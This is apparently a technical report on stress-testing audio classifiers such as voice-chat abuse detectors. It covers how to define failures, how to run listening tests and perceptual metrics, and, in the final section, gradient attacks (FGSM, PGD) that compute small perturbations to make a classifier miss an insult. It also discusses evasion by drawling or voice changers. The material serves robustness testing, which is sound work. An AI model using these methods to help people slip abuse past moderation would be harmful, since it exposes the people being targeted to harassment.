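# Testing audio classifiers against changes that leave speech and sound intelligible to people

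## What the classifier does, what people hear and what counts as a failure

An audio classifier is a model that assigns a recording to a category, such as abusive or harmless speech, a genuine or synthetic voice, or one word from a fixed list. Game companies run these models on live voice chat, and phone services use them to detect cloned voices. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) describes a system on a gaming platform that handles 10,000 requests a second at peak, in 30 languages.

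An audio classifier can change its output when a recording changes in ways that barely affect people's understanding. Fan noise, a voice changer or faint noise computed to cause an error may make it miss an insult it had correctly flagged, even though everyone in the chat still understands the insult. Testers need some knowledge of how the classifier processes a recording, and a definition of failure precise enough that two of them working separately would count the same clips.

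### From sound to a verdict

A microphone converts air pressure into a voltage, and a computer measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and a digital recording is the list of samples in order. Much speech work uses 16,000 samples a second, which can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, enough for most of what separates one speech sound from another. The classifier that Roblox publishes takes audio at this rate and works best on segments of up to 15 seconds, or 240,000 samples. A perturbation is any change to the list of samples before the classifier receives it.

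Engineers usually state the size of an added change as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. This is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the recording's power to the change's power. At 20 decibels the change has a hundredth of the recording's power, and at 40 decibels a ten-thousandth. The SNR alone doesn't show whether people can hear the change, because a faint whistle is easier to hear in a pause than under a shout.

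Many models work from a spectrogram instead of the raw samples. To make one, software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, typically about 25 milliseconds long, and computes how much energy each slice has at each frequency. The result is a grid with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. A vowel appears as a stack of horizontal bands, and an "s" as a smear near the top.

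The classifier normally gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns each score into a yes-or-no decision. Roblox's current model gives eight scores, for categories such as harassment, profanity and requests for personal information. When Roblox evaluated the previous version, it counted a clip as flagged if any score exceeded its threshold.

Operators set the threshold according to which errors they will tolerate. They can't simply lower it until they catch everything, because at a false positive rate of 1%, a service that handled 10,000 harmless clips a second would wrongly flag 100 of them every second. With thresholds set for that 1% rate, Roblox's current model catches 67.9% of abusive phrases in its English test set and 29.7% in its Greek one, so it misses about a third of the English abuse even when no one has altered the audio.

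The label also doesn't show how close the score was to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, clips that score 0.52 and 0.98 get the same label, but almost any disturbance will change the first clip's label, while changing the second's probably takes a much larger one. A tester who records only labels will have trouble explaining later why some changed so easily.

### Three ways to build one

One design transcribes the speech and then classifies the text. It can use everything built for moderating written messages, but it also inherits the speech recogniser's mistakes, and even a few of these can make it much less sensitive to harm. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) asked a text-only language model to score the safety of synthetic dialogues in which a single turn contained something harmful. The model worked from either the exact script or a transcript by Whisper, a widely used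 recogniser, which got about 2% of the words in the harmful turns wrong. They measured sensitivity as the average drop in the safety score, compared with harmless dialogues, at whichever level of severity produced the smallest drop. Sensitivity was 0.457 with the script and 0.282 with Whisper's transcript. Their explanation is that only a few words carry the harm, so a small error in the wrong place erases the evidence. If they are right, a perturbation may be able to defeat a transcript-based classifier by garbling a single word.

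Another design trains a model to classify sound directly, without a transcript. Roblox's classifier works this way because the right verdict depends on volume and tone as well as words, according to the company's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024). This approach needs a lot of labelled audio. The 2026 version of Roblox's classifier used about 250,000 hours of speech labelled by machine and another 29,000 hours labelled by people.

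An operator can also give the recording to an audio-language model, a general-purpose model that accepts sound along with written instructions and outputs text. This needs no training, only a prompt asking whether the clip is safe. The prompt is then part of the classifier. When Ivry and Watanabe compared five styles of prompt, sensitivity varied by as much as 0.4 with nothing else changed, so a tester has to choose the wording before the first test and keep it the same throughout.

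Audio-language models often make little use of tone, even though they receive the sound itself. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) reports that six models judged emotion well when the words revealed it and much worse when only the voice did. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, paired recordings with written text that contradicted the voice, such as a transcript claiming a male speaker over a female voice, and found that models followed the text in 78% of mismatched items on average. In the one model whose internals they examined, a simple probe could read the speaker's gender from the activations without error, so the model had encoded the information but failed to use it. A moderation system that passes on only the audio would not present the same conflict, so the 78% is a poor guide to how often it would err.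 *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) distinguishes models whose judgements of tone depend mostly on the words from models whose judgements follow the sound.

### What a transcript leaves out

AudioGuard, a system from April 2026, combines a transcript-based classifier with a direct one, and its test results give some idea of what each contributes. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, run two paths side by side. One path transcribes the speech with Whisper and scores the text for risks such as fraud or misinformation. The other scores the sound itself for cues such as a child's voice, a public figure's voice, gunfire or a scream. Rules then join the two sets of scores. If *s*ₖ is the score for sound cue *k*, *c*ₗ the score for content risk *l*, and each τ a threshold, a rule fires when

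*s*ₖ ≥ τₖ for every sound cue in the rule, and *c*ₗ ≥ τₗ for every content risk in the rule.

A rule against faked statements by politicians, for instance, might require both a public figure's voice and misinformation.

On the team's own speech test, which pairs risky voices with risky content, AudioGuard got both the voice and the content right for 83% of clips. Gemini 3, which the team prompted as an audio-language model, did so for 36%. On content alone, AudioGuard scored 93.6% and Gemini 3 scored 93.4%, so nearly all of the gap comes from the voice. Part of that gap reflects the test setup, because the prompt required Gemini 3 to name the celebrity, whereas AudioGuard's sound path had been trained on a list of more than 6,000 celebrities. But even an accurate transcript doesn't record who was speaking, and it doesn't help detect a scream or a gunshot.

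The rule fires only when every condition holds, so a perturbation can stop it by pushing any single score below its threshold. A system that flags a clip when *any* score is high enough is more likely to flag clips by mistake, but it is harder to defeat because the perturbation must push every high score below its threshold.

Tone is the other thing that transcripts lose. For ToxiAlert-Bench, a collection of 32,561 English clips published in May 2026, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, recorded where the harm in each clip came from:

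| Source of the harm | Clips |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 6,953 |
| Tone alone | 6,728 |
| Both | 2,551 |
| No harm | 16,329 |

Text moderation has nothing to flag in the words of the 6,728 clips in the second row, and some audio-language models did hardly better. Ba and colleagues asked models to say whether harm came from the words or the voice, and scored them by F1, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. For harm in the voice, GPT-4o scored 0.32 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.57, and the team's own classifier, which works directly from the sound, scored 83.30.

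These figures have limitations. All the tone-only clips are sarcasm, horror or sexual content, because those were the only categories in which the team consistently found harm in the voice alone. For most of these clips, GPT-4o wrote innocuous sentences and a speech synthesiser performed them in a suitable character. The team's classifier, unlike the rival models, had trained on clips from the same synthesiser, although its training data also included thousands of harmless synthetic clips so that a synthetic voice alone would not indicate harm. The proportion of tone-only clips reflects how many the team chose to make, not how common such speech is in real voice chat. The collection does show that people can agree that a clip is harmful when its transcript is innocent. Two experts labelled every clip independently, and their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is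 perfect.

### A definition of failure

Let *x* be a recording, *T* a perturbation and *T*(*x*) the changed recording. Let *f* be the category that the classifier assigns and *h* the category that listeners assign. *T*(*x*) is a failure when all three of these hold:

- *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*): the classifier is right about the original.
- *h*(*T*(*x*)) = *h*(*x*): listeners put the changed recording in the same category as the original.
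- *f*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *h*(*T*(*x*)): the classifier is wrong about the changed recording.

The definition's first condition excludes mistakes that the classifier already makes on unaltered recordings. Missing a third of English abuse in clean recordings is a serious problem, but no perturbation caused it. Testers therefore start from seed clips, which are unaltered recordings that the classifier gets right. The definition covers errors in both directions, so it is also a failure if the classifier flags a harmless joke once there is traffic in the background. With more than two categories, testers need to decide in advance which label changes count. If an insult moves from "harassment" to "profanity" and the service blocks it either way, they may reasonably choose not to count it.

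Counting the seed clips that flip gives a different number from comparing accuracy before and after a change. When Kang and colleagues mixed background noise into their speech test, AudioGuard's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3%. That 3.9-point drop is the share of clips that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. At least 4.7% of the seed clips (3.9/83.2) must therefore have failed, and the true share could be much higher.

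Everything about listeners sits in the condition on *h*, and people often run together three different properties there.

A change is *imperceptible* if a listener can't tell the altered recording from the original. For example, noise added to a voice recording may be so faint that people who hear both versions can only guess which is which.

A change leaves audio *intelligible* if a listener can still make out the words, or identify the sound if there are no words. An insult heard over a bad phone line is intelligible, even though listeners can easily tell it from a studio recording.

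A change is *label-preserving* if people would still put the recording in the same category. If someone shouts abuse through a closed door, anyone in the next room would still call it abuse, even though they can't make out the words. The muffling is therefore label-preserving, although it makes the speech unintelligible.

Changing a clip's sound can also change its meaning while leaving every word clear. For example, if someone says "nice work, genius" with a sneer, flattening the pitch may remove the insult. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) points out that emotion, the speaker's age or the setting can change the meaning of an identical transcript. If the classifier changes its verdict on the flattened clip, it may well be correct. Clear words alone therefore don't show that the classifier has failed. The next section covers how to check what listeners hear.

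Much of the early research on fooling classifiers required changes to be imperceptible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that many real adversaries don't need imperceptible changes. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Voice chat is similar in one respect, because a person hurling an insult needs the target to understand it but has little reason to care whether the audio sounds odd. Tests for this case should therefore require changes to be label-preserving, since a tester who insisted on imperceptible changes would miss most of what such a person might do.

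### One insult, three origins

Suppose a player says "you're useless, log off and don't come back", and the classifier gives the clip a score of 0.83, above the threshold of 0.5. The score for the same insult could fall to 0.41 in very different ways.

Someone could use a program to compute the change. With white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, the program can work out whether raising or lowering each sample would reduce the score, adjust all the samples slightly in those directions, and repeat until the score drops below the threshold. With black-box access, meaning access only to the outputs, it has to try variations and check how the outputs change. The result is an adversarial example in the narrow sense, a recording whose perturbation came from optimisation against a model.

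The player could also evade the classifier without any mathematics, by drawling the key word, laughing through the sentence or switching on a voice changer. This is user-made evasion. Often the player never said the plain version, so the tester has to record one for comparison.

Variation can also be unintended. The player may have an accent that was rare in the training data, sit beside a fan, or have a connection that drops packets.

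The usual categories don't separate these cases cleanly. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as consistent behaviour when the meaning relevant to the task stays the same. Two of its four kinds of robustness are environmental, which covers natural variation in things such as noise, reverberation, speaking rate and accent, and adversarial, which covers deliberately constructed perturbations and malicious inputs. A player who drawls to get past a filter has an adversarial intention, but the survey lists speaking rate under environmental variation. A test suite with one part for noise and another for computed attacks could easily miss this case.

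The origin of a failure matters partly because it affects how often the failure happens. Unintended variation is as common as its sources, such as fans and bad connections, are among users. If a microphone fault affected one clip in a thousand, a service handling 10,000 clips a second would receive ten affected clips every second. How often users evade the classifier deliberately depends on whether a trick works and whether people copy it. Computed attacks require someone with the skill and motive to make them, and the evidence so far suggests that such people are rare. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) draws on cases from Facebook and a phishing detector, among others, and concludes that real attackers mostly rely on simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about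 network intrusion detection and adds that real attackers there lack white-box access to the deployed model.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to audio. Neither work is about voice moderation, and nobody would notice and report a well-made imperceptible attack. The argument that attackers lack access to the model is also weaker here, since Roblox has published the weights of its voice classifier and people have downloaded the model more than 70,000 times. It still seems sensible to expect fan noise and drawled speech far more often than gradient-based attacks, and to treat a computed failure as evidence of what is possible, without assuming how often it occurs.

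The origin of a failure also affects how it can be repaired. Gilmer and colleagues explain that any way of altering recordings that doesn't depend on the defender's model yields a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. Fan noise, for example, stays the same after the classifier learns to cope with it. An attack computed from the model's own parameters has no fixed distribution, because once the defender retrains, the attacker can run the same procedure on the new model and get different perturbations. Evasion by users falls between the two. Training on examples of the drawl will help until players notice that it has stopped working and try something else.

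## Check that listeners still hear the same thing

The only sure way to find *h*(*T*(*x*)), the category that listeners assign to a changed recording, is to play the recording to people. Testers who skip this step may count a missed insult as a classifier error when no listener could have made out the insult either. The question they ask listeners also matters, because the same clip can score well on one kind of listening test and badly on another.

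### Asking what people heard

The most direct test is to play listeners the changed clip and ask them to label it. Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) did this in *SirenAttack*. They took one-second recordings of ten spoken commands, such as "stop", "left" and "yes", and added small computed changes that made a recogniser report a different command. They then recruited 200 native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person heard 20 original and 20 changed clips, could replay them as often as they liked, and chose one of the ten words for each. Listeners chose correctly for 93.5% of the original clips and 92.0% of the changed ones, and nobody chose the word that the attack had aimed for.

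Without the original clips for comparison, the perturbation would seem to have spoiled 8% of the clips, but listeners got 6.5% wrong even with no perturbation. With 4,000 answers of each kind, the difference is about 60 answers. The averages don't show which clips those extra mistakes came from. The perturbation might have made every clip slightly harder to make out, or it might have made a handful unintelligible to everyone, in which case the tester should remove that handful.

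A tester therefore needs several listeners for each clip and a rule for combining their answers. Requiring every listener to be correct is too strict. If each of five listeners independently gets an ordinary clip right 93.5% of the time, that rule rejects 29% of good clips (1 − 0.935⁵), while requiring a simple majority rejects about 0.25%.

The list of ten words also made the task easier than real listening, because someone who caught only the "st" of "stop" could still pick the right answer. People in a voice chat have no such list, and neither do listeners in a transcription test. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, played 25 colleagues and friends a sentence either in its original form or under one of four attacks, and asked them to write down the sentence and any words they heard in the background.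 Everyone wrote the sentence correctly. Three people reported background words, and one of them made out "please", which was part of the phrase that the attack had planted for the recogniser.

Each person sensibly transcribed only one version, because people who have already heard the clean sentence tend to hear it again through the noise. But that left only about five people per version. If one listener in three misheard a version, there would still be about a 13% chance that all five got it right. The result is encouraging for clear read speech, but it is little evidence that people would still understand mumbled insults in a noisy game.

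### Asking whether people can hear the change

Much of the research on attacks tests instead whether listeners notice the perturbation at all. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) ran three versions of this test in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Their perturbations relied on auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. They compared these with an earlier attack from *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which limits the size of the change without accounting for masking. They recruited 80 people online, gave each person one version of the test with 20 tasks, and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers.

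| Question and answer | Unaltered clips | Earlier attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? Yes | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two sounds more natural? The original | – | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? Yes | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The masked clips seemed hardly noisier than clean ones when heard alone. They were easier to spot when compared directly with the original, and listeners preferred the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

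The last row needs correcting because people reported a difference in 15% of the identical pairs. If they imagine differences at the same rate elsewhere, the 24% who reported a difference for the masked attack imply a true detection rate of about 11% ((24 − 15)/(100 − 15)). The same calculation gives about 72% for the earlier attack. This correction is possible only if the test includes identical pairs. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes a test with 35 participants and 30 pairs, 9 of them identical. Without such pairs, a bored participant who answered "identical" every time would count as evidence that the attack was imperceptible.

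Qin and colleagues also made examples meant to survive the echoes of a simulated room while staying as quiet as possible. These needed larger changes. When asked about noise, 83% of listeners reported hearing it in these examples, compared with 6% for clean audio. They picked out the original in 89% of pairs and judged 71% of pairs to be different.

The figure for clean audio was 19% in the first study and 6% in the second. Qin and colleagues believe that the obviously noisy examples in the second study made clean clips easier to recognise as clean. Listeners in the first study also improved with practice, and were about 3% better at telling the clips apart in the second half of the session. Percentages from different listening tests are therefore hard to compare, and each session needs its own clean clips.

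None of the three questions was about what the person in the recording said. The 83% shows that the more robust attack is audible, but listeners may still have understood every word. Someone testing voice moderation should keep the audibly altered clips if their original labels still apply.

The order of questions can give away the answer too. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), Yakura and Sakuma hid spoken commands in music and played each of six clips three times to 25 people. After the first playing, they asked only whether anything sounded abnormal. Then they told listeners the clip contained a voice and asked what words they heard, and finally gave them a list of phrases to choose from. Even with the list, only one or two people chose the right phrase for five of the six clips. Ettenhofer and colleagues similarly waited until late in their survey to ask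 the questions that teach people what an attack sounds like. For a clip containing an insult, the equivalent is to ask "what did this person say?" before asking whether it was abusive.

### Asking how good it sounds

A quality rating is quick to collect. Listeners score each clip on a short scale, and the tester averages the scores into a mean opinion score. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to assess attacks on the component that converts speech into units for a language model. Twenty volunteers heard four sentences, each in its original form and under three attacks, and scored each version from 0 to 5. The ranges reported with the results are 95% confidence intervals.

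| Attack | Quality | Content | Same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SemAttack (the team's own) | 3.01 ± 0.28 | 4.32 ± 0.19 | 3.87 ± 0.25 |
| E2E-VGuard | 2.67 ± 0.21 | 4.29 ± 0.17 | 3.98 ± 0.20 |
| AudioShield | 2.63 ± 0.30 | 3.32 ± 0.31 | 1.66 ± 0.33 |

The team claims that the audio stays usable, not that the attack is imperceptible, and compares the noise to that of a café or a street. The evidence for usability is thin. Zhang and colleagues treat 3 as the level at which noise becomes acceptable, but the interval around the listeners' score of 3.01 runs from 2.73 to 3.29, so the ratings don't establish whether the attack reaches that level.

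The other two attacks have almost the same quality score, but their content scores differ by nearly a full point, so quality alone would not have distinguished them. However, the questionnaire displayed the sentence while the clip played. Words in noise are much easier to hear after reading them, so the content score of 4.32 is probably higher than it would have been for people hearing the sentence for the first time.

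Listeners also use rating scales differently, and some don't listen carefully. *Dompteur* (2021), which tests a speech recogniser modified to ignore sounds that people can't hear, reports a rating test with two fixed points, the original recording and a deliberately bad version called the anchor. The anchor combined the noise from three attacks at a level at least 6 decibels worse than any of them. A participant who rates the anchor above the attacks is probably not paying attention.

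Asking listeners to choose between two clips avoids the rating scale. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, used both methods with 200 volunteers, 50 of whom had a musical background. They altered ten-second music clips in six ways: three kinds of added noise, a change of pitch, a change of speed, and compression of the loudness range. At least five people rated the similarity of each of 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. In a further 45,000 trials, a volunteer heard an original and two altered versions, then chose the version closer to the original. That is every pairing of the six versions for 3,000 originals, though the paper starts from 1,000 tracks and doesn't explain how they became 3,000.

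The team applied these changes with random settings and optimised none of them against a model, so this report classes them as noise and everyday transformations, although the team calls them adversarial. The study is still valuable for judging automatic measures because it has many human answers to compare the measures with.

### Measures that need no listeners

Liu and colleagues computed a range of standard measures for the same clips and compared how the measures and the listeners ranked them. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Against the similarity ratings, the measures' correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.35, with SNR the lowest. Against the forced choices, the best measure reached 0.44. A model that the team trained for this purpose reached 0.65, but it was tested on the same six kinds of change it was trained on, so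 it may do worse on others.

The SNR does badly partly because it ignores masking. In the study by Ettenhofer and colleagues, the attack without masking had an average SNR of 22.74 decibels, and listeners judged its clips clean 14% of the time. The attack shaped by masking had a lower average SNR of 7.06 decibels, which means about 37 times as much added power for the same recording, yet listeners judged its clips clean more often, 36% of the time. Du and colleagues cite a recording-industry rule that imperceptible noise needs an SNR of at least 20 decibels. The attack without masking met that rule on average, but listeners judged most of its clips not clean.

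For changes of speed or pitch, the SNR is close to meaningless. Software subtracts the original from the changed recording, sample by sample, and treats the difference as noise. If a clip runs 1% fast, after one second it is 160 samples ahead, and the subtraction compares sounds that no longer line up. The difference between two unrelated signals of equal power has twice the power of either, so the SNR is near −3 decibels for a change that many people wouldn't notice. Zhang and colleagues measured an SNR of about −2.4 decibels for AudioShield, which rebuilds the speech instead of just adding noise to it, but found that listeners could still follow some of the content.

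Another common figure is relative peak loudness, which Carlini and Wagner used for their attack. It compares the largest sample of the perturbation δ with the largest sample of the recording *x*:

relative peak loudness = 20 log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |*x*ᵢ|)

A more negative decibel value means a quieter change. Many papers give only the perturbation's peak on the 16-bit audio scale, where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. A peak change of 500 is 500/32,768, or about 0.0153, of full scale. The base-10 logarithm of that is −1.816, and multiplying by 20 gives about −36 decibels relative to full scale.

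That answer describes the change relative to the loudest sound that the format can hold, and few recordings are that loud. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, report that a peak change of 500 was only 29.4 decibels below the peaks of their own speech clips, which implies that the clips typically peaked at around 14,800. In a quiet recording the same change is more prominent still:

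| Peak change | Below full scale | Below a clip that peaks at 14,800 | Below a clip that peaks at 3,277 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 dB | 43 dB | 30 dB |
| 500 | 36 dB | 29 dB | 16 dB |
| 3,277 (a tenth of full scale) | 20 dB | 13 dB | 0 dB |

Hussain and colleagues call a change of 500 "fairly perceptible" and note that 31 decibels is roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. A perturbation described as "36 decibels" in one paper may be the same as one described as "29 decibels" in another.

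Peak figures and SNRs are also not interchangeable. In one second of audio, a one-sample click of height 500 has the same peak as a buzz that alternates between 500 and −500 throughout. At 16,000 samples a second, the buzz has 16,000 times the power, so its SNR is 42 decibels lower.

Two other measures approximate human hearing. PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) estimates how loud each part of the original and the changed recording would seem to a person, and converts the differences into a predicted quality rating between about −0.5 and 4.5. STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) splits both recordings into frequency bands and short time segments, then measures how closely the rises and falls in energy match. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score predicts that people will understand more words.

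Intelligibility and quality scores can diverge. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports a near-perfect intelligibility score (STOI) of 0.97 but a quality score (PESQ) of only 3.0 for about four hours of adversarial Polish speech with an SNR of 27 decibels. The paper attributes the lower quality score mainly to a faint, steady hiss in the pauses between words, which would bother a listener without obscuring the speech.

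How far to trust these scores depends on how different the clips are. In *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), 14 listeners each rated 80 samples that included originals, random noise and several attacks, and PESQ had a correlation of 0.90 with their ratings across samples. In *From the perspective of perceptual speech quality* (2025), where the recordings differed only subtly in quality, the correlation was 0.45 for PESQ and 0.20 for STOI, but 0.87 for ESTOI, an extended version of STOI. Measures can probably separate good audio from bad more easily than they can rank clips that sound much the same. If so, PESQ is useful for discarding ruined clips but a poor way to certify that a change is imperceptible. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) reports the SNR alongside ESTOI and POLQA, another quality measure, which is better than relying on one number.

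Some newer measures are themselves neural networks, so an attack can fool them too. UTMOS predicts a listener's rating from the changed clip alone. The UTMOS study produced clips whose predicted scores stayed the same even though PESQ and the researchers' own listening showed severe damage. If a search program keeps clips based only on such a network's score, it may find the network's mistakes instead of the classifier's.

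### When a speech recogniser judges intelligibility

It is tempting to check intelligibility by running the changed clip through a speech recogniser and comparing the transcript with the original words. The usual score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the recogniser replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number spoken. Suppose the speaker says "you're useless, log off and don't come back" and the transcript reads "you're useful, log off and come back". One substitution and one deletion in eight words give an error rate of 25%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

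People and recognisers fail on different clips. Zhang and colleagues ran nine recognisers on English speech altered by T-SemAttack, and the average word error rate rose from 2.6% to 81.9%. The team had used two of the nine as targets when computing the attack, but the other seven still averaged about 60%. Listeners gave clips from the same English collection 4.32 out of 5 for content. Seeing the sentence on the screen may have raised their scores, but it is hard to believe that they missed more than half the words.

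A tester who keeps only clips with a word error rate below, say, 20% would discard many of these as unintelligible. But they are the clips to look for when testing a classifier that transcribes speech before judging it, because the person receiving the insult understands it while the system mistranscribes it. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) defines its target as a recording that a person transcribes correctly and a recogniser does not, and reports that human annotators did better than leading recognisers on the altered speech. Filtering with a recogniser removes such failures before anyone counts them, so the system under test seems more robust than it is. The effect is worst when the filter and the system use the same recogniser, but using a different one doesn't solve the problem, as T-SemAttack's results on seven recognisers it never targeted show.

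A recogniser can also correctly transcribe a clip that people can't understand. Du and colleagues describe earlier attacks that used sounds meaningless to people but that machines recognised as commands. A correct transcript is therefore fair evidence that ordinary noisy speech is intelligible, but weaker evidence for a clip generated by an attack. Testers can still save money by using a recogniser to sort clips rather than reject them. Listeners then spot-check the clips it transcribes correctly and hear all the ones it garbles.

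### When the label isn't in the words

A perfect human transcript does little to check the label if the classifier's job is to recognise emotion, age or identity. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) explain that speech recognition tries to discard differences between speakers, whereas speaker recognition treats differences between words as noise. A perturbation that preserves the correct label for one task can therefore make the label for the other wrong.

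Listeners gave AudioShield's clips 3.32 for content but only 1.66 for sounding like the same speaker. If a speaker recogniser no longer matched these clips to the original person, that result would be consistent with the listeners' ratings, and the tester shouldn't count it as a failure.

Pitch shifting is a common example of this problem. The music study shifted pitch by up to five semitones, which multiplies every frequency by up to 1.33. A woman's voice at 200 hertz would move to about 267 hertz, where many children speak. AudioGuard, the moderation system described earlier, uses a child's voice as one of its cues. If it reports a child after such a shift, the report may be correct, because people may hear a child too. A change of pitch can also alter the emotion people hear, as in the earlier example of the sneer. The size of shift that changes a label will vary with the speaker and the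 category, so a limit that is safe for word recognition needs a new listening test before it is used for age or emotion.

Testers should ask listeners to make the same judgement as the classifier. For an emotion classifier, listeners should choose from the classifier's list of emotions, without seeing a transcript or hearing the original clip first. For a speaker recogniser, they should hear the changed clip and another recording of the same person, then say whether the speakers match. Some pairs should come from different people, as controls. For abuse that depends on tone, testers should ask about the speaker's attitude as well as the words.

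Cloned-voice detectors are an exception, because people often can't tell a good clone from a real voice. The correct label depends on how the recording was made, so adding traffic noise doesn't change it. Listeners can confirm that the speech is still clear and the voice still recognisable, but their guess about whether the voice is synthetic shouldn't decide the label. A heavily processed genuine voice is harder to label, and the tester has to decide in advance whether a person speaking through a voice changer counts as genuine.

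### Which clips to play to people

A program can alter far more clips than a tester can play to five people each. Checking a random sample of all the altered clips is less informative than it looks, because clips that have lost their original label tend to be among the apparent failures. Suppose a program generates 10,000 clips and 200 of them no longer carry the original label. The classifier's output changes on all 200, as listeners' answers would, and it also makes 300 real mistakes. In a random sample of all the clips, only about 2% would be bad. But 40% of the 500 apparent failures are bad, so the error finding rate, the share of generated clips that the classifier gets wrong, is 3% rather than 5%.

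Testers should check the apparent failures first, playing them to listeners mixed with original clips and with changed clips that the classifier got right, so that listeners can't guess which answer is expected. If there are too many failures to play, a random sample of 300 will usually give the share in which the change altered what people hear to within about six percentage points.

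## Search for the smallest change that flips the output

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem: of all the changes that make the classifier wrong about a recording, find the smallest. For a seed clip *x* with the correct label *y*, the program has to

minimise size(δ) such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*

while keeping every sample of *x* + δ within the range that the audio format allows. This search is untargeted, because any wrong label will do. In a targeted search the program has to reach one particular wrong label, *t*, so the condition becomes *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*. That is usually harder, unless the classifier has only two labels.

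The size of a change could mean the most it alters any sample, its total power, the number of frequencies it alters, or how far it rises above what people can hear. These measures can rank the same changes differently, so a tester has to choose one before the search starts.

### Why tiny changes add up

As an illustration, take a linear classifier, which multiplies each sample by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

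*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

A higher *z* means the clip looks more abusive. The one-second recording has 16,000 samples, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. The program may change each sample by 0.00305 of full scale, which is 100 on the 16-bit scale.

Suppose the program lowers every sample with a positive weight and raises every sample with a negative one. Each change lowers *z* by only 0.05 × 0.00305, or about 0.00015, but all 16,000 together lower it by 2.44. If the program picks the signs at random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and *z* typically shifts by √16,000 × 0.05 × 0.00305, or about 0.02. The two sets of changes have the same peak and power, but the first moves *z* about 126 times as far.

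For example, the insult from earlier scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.5. If the classifier turns *z* into a score with the standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then 0.83 corresponds to a *z* of about 1.59. The aligned change lowers *z* to −0.85 and the score to 0.30, so the classifier misses the insult. A typical random change leaves the score between 0.82 and 0.84.

For a linear classifier, the program can also calculate the smallest change exactly. It needs to lower *z* by 1.59, and each unit of change per sample lowers *z* by 16,000 × 0.05 = 800, so each sample must change by 1.59/800, or about 0.002 of full scale (65 on the 16-bit scale).

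For small enough changes to a recording, most neural networks behave roughly like a linear classifier whose weights depend on that recording. These weights are the gradient, and the standard attacks differ mainly in how they use it.

### Following the gradient

During training, developers measure a model's mistakes with a loss, a number that is low when the model gives the right label a high score. They adjust the model's weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the recording to raise the loss. For each sample in the recording, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that sample increased slightly. Backpropagation, which developers also use in training, computes all 16,000 rates in one forward and one backward pass through the model.

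The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, give the formula as

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*x*, *y*))

where *J* is the loss, ∇ₓ*J* its gradient with respect to the samples, and ε the size of the change. Every sample moves by exactly ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. For the linear classifier above, this gives the best possible change of that size. For a neural network, the gradient at the original recording may be a poor guide by the time the samples have moved, so a single large step can overshoot or even make the right label more secure.

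Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start with δ = 0, or with a small random change.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at *x* + δ.
3. Move each sample by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any sample's total change now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. This is the projection.
5. Stop if the label has flipped or the steps have run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

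In symbols, each round is δ ← clip_ε(δ + α · sign(∇*J*(*x* + δ, *y*))). For a targeted attack, the program uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step.

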